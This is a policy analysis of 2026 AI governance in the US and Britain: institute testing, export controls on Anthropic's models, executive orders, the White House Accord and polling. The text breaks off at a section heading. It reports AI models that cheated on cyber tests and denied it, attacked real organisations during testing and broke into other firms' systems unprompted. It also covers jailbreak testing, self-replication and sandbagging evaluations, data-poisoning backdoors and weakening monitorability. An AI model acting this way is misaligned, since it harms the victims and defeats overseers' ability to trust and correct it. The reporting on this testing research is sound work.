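American chip policy shifted from restricting exports toward promoting them. Biden's officials issued the "AI diffusion" rule a week before Trump's inauguration. It let companies sell advanced chips freely to 18 close allies, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to bar sales to China. One aim was to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The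 department said the caps would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class. That week Trump was in the Gulf promoting sales of American AI technology, including for a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

Policy on China changed more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a reduced-performance chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it reversed the ban, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. Commerce issued rules for these sales in January 2026.

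Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks and Nvidia, argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of customers. This is plausible for chips that China can nearly match, but it is less convincing for the H200, because DeepSeek had named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck and Trump's AI Action Plan called for tighter controls. Taking a share of the revenue does not reduce a security risk, so the payments suggest that commercial aims had become more important. Even with permission, sales were not guaranteed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying American chips.

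### Money for safety testing

Britain founded its safety institute with £100 million (about $130 million), and the American institute has had much less. Twelve Genesis projects received more than the British sum in October 2026, and Abilene cost about 240 times that sum.

The ratio to Abilene exaggerates the difference in government priorities, because private investors paid for the data centre. Companies also pay to train the models that testers examine, and they do much of the testing themselves, at their own expense rather than from public budgets. The categories overlap too. In 2023 British ministers promised their safety institute priority access to Isambard-AI. Genesis includes work on detecting biological threats and tracing nuclear material, which could reduce catastrophic risk even though it isn't budgeted as AI safety.

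Private sites like Abilene still matter to the institutes' budgets, because they let developers train more capable models for the testers to examine.

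## What the renamed safety institutes went on doing

In 2025 Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. British ministers said the work would not change, while some critics saw the start of a retreat from safety. By late 2026 both institutes had done enough work under their new names to test these views.

The American and British institutes were never similar in size. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's roughly $80 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's funding did not fall when it was renamed. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that a 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million for the institute and that Congress approved up to $10 million again in January 2026. But the same sum buys less thorough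 testing when there are more models and each can do more. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad.

Neither government's announcements give a useful headcount. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the British testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. ABC News called the American centre "tiny".

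### How a pre-deployment test works

In both countries, developers give testers access to their models under voluntary agreements. CAISI's latest agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. Outside testers can usually prompt a model and read its output, but they rarely see the calculations inside it.

The institutes also test models for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the British institute's methods. The simplest tests are sets of questions and hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. In longer tasks, a model might write a laboratory procedure, which graders score against a list of requirements. In the most realistic tests, the model works as an agent, using software tools by itself in a simulated environment such as a practice computer network. Where possible, the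 researchers compare the model's scores with human experts' scores.

They normally run each task ten times per model, which gives only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on that task. A model with a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt would still succeed three or fewer times, or seven or more, in about a third of such sets of ten attempts. Averages over many tasks are more reliable.

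In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack. It found that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. A model can solve separate tasks and still fail to combine them, so completing the simulation is better evidence that it could help a real attacker. A real network may be harder to attack than the simulation if its owners are watching for intruders.

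Specialist testers also search for jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests), and record how much effort each one takes. For some kinds of malicious request, they needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. They still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can fix the problems before many people use the model. In 2025, joint biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, listed this work among its main achievements in *Our 2025 year in review*.

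If a developer ignores the findings, the AI Security Institute can publish them or warn ministers, but it can't delay the release. It did not ask for that power even when it began drawing up best practice for developers in October 2026. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was not seeking to "mandate requirements".

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a particular ability. They argue that such tests cannot show that it lacks a hidden aim, because a model that conceals the aim during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. They want testers to examine models' internal activity as well. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but this required more access than outside testers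 normally have.

British testers checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most did not admit it when asked. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so testers have to read the records of what it did as well as its score.

### What the British institute found

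For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview ten months after the renaming, based on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. That total combines models tested before and after the renaming, but Beaumont said the institute had tested more frontier systems in 2025 than ever before.

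The main findings of the AI Security Institute report were:

- **Hacking.** Models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 one model became the first to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of human experience. The length of task that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Models outperformed people with doctorates on open-ended questions and were up to 90% better at solving problems with laboratory experiments.
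- **Loss of control.** Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could deliberately underperform when told to. The researchers had no evidence of models attempting either spontaneously.
- **Effects on people.** Models had become more persuasive, and over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

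In one British experiment, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virus experiment, compared with people using only the internet. Hong and colleagues' American trial found no significant benefit from AI when novices had to do the laboratory work. The British researchers confirmed only selected procedures in a laboratory, so their findings are stronger evidence about what models know than about what an attacker could do with that knowledge.

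In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also found that two leading Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The narrower gap leaves governments less time to prepare between the first tests of a dangerous ability and its appearance in a model that anyone can download.

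The institute also studied human control of AI that year. In May it published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed up with results from the institute's pre-deployment tests. A common way to control an AI agent is to have a second model read its actions and written reasoning and block harmful steps. According to the paper, many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

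Testing itself had become risky. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests. These incidents are evidence that loss of control was no longer only a theoretical concern, though they are far from the lasting loss that officials feared in 2023. They also mean that testers need strong barriers between simulated targets and the real internet.

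Besides testing models, the institute published a study of AI persuasion in *Science* in 2025, with over 76,000 participants. That year it also worked with Anthropic on the largest study so far of how corrupted training data can plant hidden weaknesses in a model. It released its testing software for free, and other governments and companies now use it. Its research programmes attracted thousands of proposals. These figures come from Beaumont, who had an obvious interest in presenting the year as a success, but the *Science* paper and the software are public, so others can check them.

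### CAISI's new mission and its missing reports

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. CAISI was to develop voluntary standards, evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Its mission still included testing for some catastrophic risks, but now also included promoting American industry. Its evaluation of DeepSeek that September served both purposes.

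CAISI continued testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldman reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Testers can evaluate one model several times, so CAISI may not have tested more models than the British institute.

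CAISI's leadership was much less stable. The first director left shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 officials dismissed another director, Collin Burns, days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and unnamed administration officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

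CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News. By then, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Without the reports, outsiders must rely on CAISI's own statements for the number of evaluations it has done, and they cannot judge the quality of those evaluations.

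The White House meanwhile took a larger role in CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI in the spring. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

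Critics worried that political appointees might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to detect this while the reports are unpublished.

By October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had started using "super intelligence" to mean any AI, and the State Department ordered its staff to use the term in emails, speeches and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). This second renaming does look like a change of label only, because it was part of a government-wide change in vocabulary.

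### The network and the dispute over British access

In December 2025 the institutes' international network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presented this as a commitment to rigorous evidence. The name suits the network, whose first joint exercise had shown how easily small differences in method change a test result. But "measurement" is a broader aim than safety, and it does not commit members to testing for dangerous abilities.

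Less than a year later, in September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute, a fellow member, until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, that these were American companies, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

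Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing there, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The American reason made some sense for a model that could find flaws in important computer systems, but it was a better argument for delaying a public release than for excluding a small group of allied testers. The British institute had more experience and far more money than CAISI, and its testers might have found problems that the Americans missed.

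On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented. The British institute's budget and remit had not changed during the dispute, but for a few weeks a foreign government had restricted its most important work by making a request to two companies.

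### Which subjects survived

The table compares the subjects that the British institute's founders chose in 2023 with its work after the renaming.

| Subject | Founders' plan, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Continued and expanded |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Continued |
| Loss of control | Included | Continued, with new work on oversight |
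| Manipulation | Included | Continued as research on persuasion |
| Bias | Included | Dropped |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Not a separate area | New criminal misuse team |

The British renaming therefore changed the institute's remit as well as its name. Beaumont described the remit as "clearer, more focused", and none of the ten achievements he listed concerned bias. The government's other programmes on bias support tools and research on fairness, which is different from having experts test a frontier model for discrimination before its release.

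After the British institute was renamed, its research on loss of control continued and more of its findings became public, which contradicts the claim that renaming left safety work with little substance. The new name may have had little to do with this growth, since developers were also releasing more capable models that needed testing. Seth and Sankarapu describe a retreat in how governments talk about catastrophic risk, and that claim is better supported than a claim of a retreat in British testing would be.

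The claim fits CAISI better, but only in part. Its agreements covered more developers after the renaming, but its budget stayed flat, and it lost its permanent leadership, some of its independence and its public reports. Most of these losses came roughly a year after Lutnick changed the name, so the renaming doesn't explain them well. The turnover of directors and the White House's growing interest in frontier models are more likely causes.

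It is hardest to tell what CAISI does about loss of control. Its tasks under the AI Action Plan did not include testing whether models evade human oversight, and its DeepSeek tests examined agents hijacked by attackers, not agents pursuing the model's own aims. CAISI may have studied loss of control in unpublished evaluations.

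## How governments responded to dangerous abilities in 2026

The British and American institutes could warn about a dangerous model but could not stop its release. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced a company to take two models off the market, a much stronger measure than Joe Biden's reporting rules, which Donald Trump had revoked nearly 17 months earlier.

### Claude Mythos and the withdrawn draft

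On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Such a model can help defenders repair flaws, but it can also help attackers exploit them. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from general release and shared it with more than 40 organisations so they could fix software first, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

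No law required this caution, and another developer with a similar model might have sold it immediately. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government vet new models before release, as it does drugs. Officials instead spent weeks negotiating a voluntary scheme in which companies could submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

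Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. News organisations reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had objected, though PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay. Sacks had left his White House post in March. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), he dropped his opposition once officials had shortened the review to 30 days. If those reports are right, the shortened review is better evidence of outside influence than any lobbying total, because officials changed a specific provision after a specific person objected to it.

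### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the revised order twelve days after withdrawing the draft. Some industry officials had wanted a review of only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

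1. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models exceed it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

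Under the framework, a developer that wanted to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 September could let officials start testing it on 2 August, 30 days earlier. The order sets no date for public release, no limit on how long the banks could have the model to themselves, and no criteria for which organisations count as "trusted". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that press reports of a 30-day wait before public release were therefore a misreading of the text. A model could in principle stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.

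Developers take part voluntarily. The White House added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) defended this focus because cyber abilities are easier to measure. Testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it, but they still disagree about how to measure help with a biological weapon. That is a good reason to begin with cyber tests, but testing only cyber abilities leaves out other weapons that Trump's AI Action Plan had named as a concern.

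Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. Trump told agencies to secure their computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate fixes for software flaws. He gave a large part of this work to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which had lost a third of its staff under his administration, the Brennan Center noted.

### The security memorandum and the Pentagon dispute

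On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It replaced Biden's national security memorandum, which Trump had left in place in January 2025. The first of its four "pillars" is faster adoption, and the memorandum tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires testing and says AI systems must be "steerable" and "controllable", meaning that people can shape, monitor and correct a system's behaviour.

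Under another provision, no company may be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

This provision followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center, but the two sides were still in court that summer.

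Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, cited the testing requirements and a ban on unlawful surveillance as signs of greater caution. The privacy group EPIC took nearly the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both have a point, because Trump strengthened the government's control over the AI it uses and weakened its suppliers' ability to limit how it is used. Whether that makes military AI safer depends on how well the Pentagon restrains itself.

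### Two models leave the market

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was the public version, released with safeguards against misuse. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

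An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration that found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. It also said that the US government and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if every model with a narrow weakness had to be withdrawn. British testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, which supports this argument.

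Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal difficulty was whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law in three published opinions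 between 2009 and 2014. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

Export law does not treat compiled software as a release of its source code just because a skilled person could partly reconstruct that code. This would weaken one reply Commerce could make, that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its letter covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

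Commerce began to relax the ban three days later, letting selected American organisations that protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He kept the option of reimposing the ban. Some European lawmakers called it an American "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American AI.

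Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials. Allies of the administration denied any connection to the dispute. A purely political motive is less likely because two weeks later officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which they had no such dispute. But officials sent OpenAI only a request, while they gave Anthropic an order. This may be partly because Anthropic's Fable was already on sale, so a request to delay its launch would have been useless.

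### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch, but at the Trump administration's request it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report that officials would approve customers case by case. The officials reportedly hoped the delay would help intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got access.

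OpenAI did not consider the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also admitted in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. The company accepted the limited release as a short-term step but objected to a lasting restriction because it would keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

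The framework Trump ordered on 2 June was due in early August. Officials reportedly completed it on time but kept it secret. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that about 100 organisations already had early access to restricted models under unpublished criteria. She also cited a report that, within days of the June order, the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

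De Mooy accepted that governments may reasonably review such models before release and keep some technical details secret. But she wanted governments to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, a deadline after which a developer may release its model, and a way to appeal. American export rules for encryption and computer hardware already worked this way, with public thresholds and classified methods of assessment. Her proposal deals fairly well with the objection that publication would harm security. Knowing that a review lasts 30 days would help a developer plan a launch but would be of little use to an attacker.

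### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems without being told to, which gave officials a new reason to worry. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of AI companies met at the White House and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it.

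The one-page accord calls for four layers of control over advanced models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Each layer is supposed to catch failures in the one before it. If a company's controls failed to stop an agent from entering another firm's network, its monitoring staff should notice. If they missed it or kept quiet, an outside auditor might find the problem, and the board could demand changes. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors would assess whether systems work as their designers intended.

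This covers part of the danger of losing control, which the June order had left out. But the layers' independence depends on the people in them, and a company that disliked an audit could ignore it without breaking any law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he might create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but he named no members. The text allows for future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks thought the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

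### Trump's controls and Biden's duties

The table compares the reporting duty in Biden's Executive Order 14110 with what the Trump administration did in 2026.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Order of 2 June and its framework | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No statute named | Export control law, on a disputed reading | None |
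| Publicity | Public rules, confidential company reports | Public order, classified tests, secret framework | Private letter, later published by Bloomberg | Public text |
| Scope | Any company above a compute threshold | Models the NSA director designates for cyber abilities | Two models from one company | Six companies |
| Force | Compulsory reports, but no power to stop a release | Voluntary on paper | A ban in effect the same day | Promises |

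Biden's order covered more developers and more kinds of danger than the Trump administration's actions, and a company could tell from its published threshold whether it had to report. Trump's officials had no general rule, but they stopped the sale of one company's models and delayed another's. The Center for American Progress called Biden's requirements small by comparison, which is right about their force but not their breadth.

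The lack of a general rule may also have made the government's response harsher. Just Security's analysis of the letter argued that Commerce might be limited to private orders to individual companies unless the administration considered broader safety rules. A law that let officials require a fix by a deadline, for example, might have dealt with Fable's weakness without cutting off every customer.

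Reviving Biden's reporting requirement alone would probably have changed little in these two cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown the government their models. Compulsory reports matter more when a developer doesn't want to cooperate.

### Is it licensing?

The administration says it has created no licensing system, and the June order explicitly rules one out. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defence.

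Critics on the left and right think the government's actions matter more than the disclaimer. The Center for American Progress argued that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because officials were deciding which models companies could release, when, and to whom. It feared that a president could use this power to favour friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. It offered no evidence that this had happened and accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

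Adam Thierer, who had welcomed much of Trump's earlier deregulation, said after the ban that government vetting was "not voluntary at all". He also worried that officials could suddenly force companies they disliked to withdraw their products (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). When Trump signed the order, a writer for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had argued that it would work as an involuntary approval system. He thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

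Writers in Just Security disagreed about what was wrong with the June order. One thought it gave the White House and a few large companies too much discretion. Those companies might welcome secret rules they had helped to write, especially if smaller rivals never became "trusted partners". Another thought the order was too weak, because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a reckless developer or one that later changes its mind. Both could be right, since an informal system can give officials great influence over companies that depend on their goodwill and almost none over a developer willing to defy them.

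Under an ordinary licence, a company needs permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it acts without it. GPT-5.6 fits the first part, since OpenAI waited for the administration's agreement before the full launch. The penalty is less certain because no leading developer is known to have released a model against the government's wishes, but every developer had seen what Commerce did to Anthropic. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the power officials had over the leading American companies in the summer of 2026, though it suggests more order than there was, since an ordinary licence also comes with published criteria and usually a right of appeal.

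Many of the critics do not object to the power itself. Anthropic said in its statement on the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave AI safety new prominence in late November. The AI Security Institute briefed him on the growing risks in a letter of 29 November, and he asked it to publish the letter the next day. He had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham concluded that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He based this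 forecast on what the institute and the companies had told him. No government had reported that AI had reached that point.

He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
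- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims resemble what companies and governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul. Burnham's emphasis on AI that improves itself is newer and goes well beyond the "security" that Britain had put in its institute's name. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised it would publish details of proposed international standards.

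Burnham also ordered a review of cyber defences across government after a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The speed of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The Budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is five times what Britain first gave its safety institute, but the announcement did not say how much would go to testing.

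The compact has no agreed text, and Britain still lacks the AI law that ministers promised in 2024. American support is uncertain after the Trump administration said in Delhi that it rejected global governance of AI, though the accord that Trump signed in September, like the compact, deals with independent checks.

### Reversal or addition?

Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the June order a fundamental shift. The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" described it as a continuation of Trump's approach, because he had always preferred broad discretion and deals with powerful companies to ordinary rules. This account explains his methods well but is weaker on why he used them to restrict American AI models, which he had promised to free from government interference.

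His stated priorities hardly changed. He opened the June order by promising not to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, and put adoption first in the security memorandum. On the day he signed the accord, he backed rapid construction of data centres. He restored none of Biden's reporting duties. In Britain, Burnham created a Cabinet committee to manage AI safely, but also asked it to unlock AI's opportunities.

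The evidence therefore suggests that governments added security controls rather than reversing their turn toward AI opportunity. They still wanted faster development and wider use of AI, and avoided imposing general duties on developers. But the American government abandoned one important part of its earlier policy, the idea that companies alone should decide when to release a model.

Officials had often argued that they could deal with dangers as they appeared. In June they did act within hours of sending a letter. But they had more than two months to prepare after the announcement of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose not to put the model on general sale.

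## What the public wanted, and how legislators and voters acted

From 2024 to 2026, most people in the United States, Britain and the European Union told pollsters they wanted rules for AI. Legislators followed that preference unevenly. In November 2026, dozens of American towns and counties voted on one part of the subject, whether to restrict data centres.

### What people told pollsters

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. About four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Safety advocates and Donald Trump's advisers could therefore both accurately cite the survey in support of their positions.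 People may want the country to stay ahead and doubt that safety rules would make it lose its lead, or they may never have weighed the two goals against each other.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults a vaguer question, which named no particular rule or cost. The results, published in April 2025, showed that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

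In Britain, the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. Laws and regulation would make 72% of them more comfortable with AI, they said, up from 62% about two years earlier. When asked about enforcement powers, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Two years later, ministers still had not introduced the AI law they had promised.

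In a European Commission Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people, published in February 2025, 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, though most also viewed it positively. EU lawmakers later postponed the AI Act's rules for recruitment tools until December 2027. The delay is in tension with the survey results but doesn't contradict them, since nobody asked respondents how soon the rules should start.

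Most of these answers date from before the turn or from its first months. Americans' concern about AI's impact on the environment grew afterwards. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% were very or extremely concerned, up from 41% a year earlier.

### How the question changes the answer

Gallup put AI safety and data security in the same answer, so some of the 80% who chose it may have been thinking of stolen passwords rather than biological weapons. A CNBC poll from October 2026 also combined two issues, continued development and regulation, in one answer. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI "while Congress works on regulations", and 27% preferred a pause.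 Someone who strongly favours regulation could choose the first option, because it implies that rules are coming.

Support for data centres also depends on how close they would be. Only 29% of the same MAGA supporters would accept one within ten miles of their home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) described a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A politician could cite this poll to describe the public as either evenly divided or firmly opposed.

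### The fight over preemption

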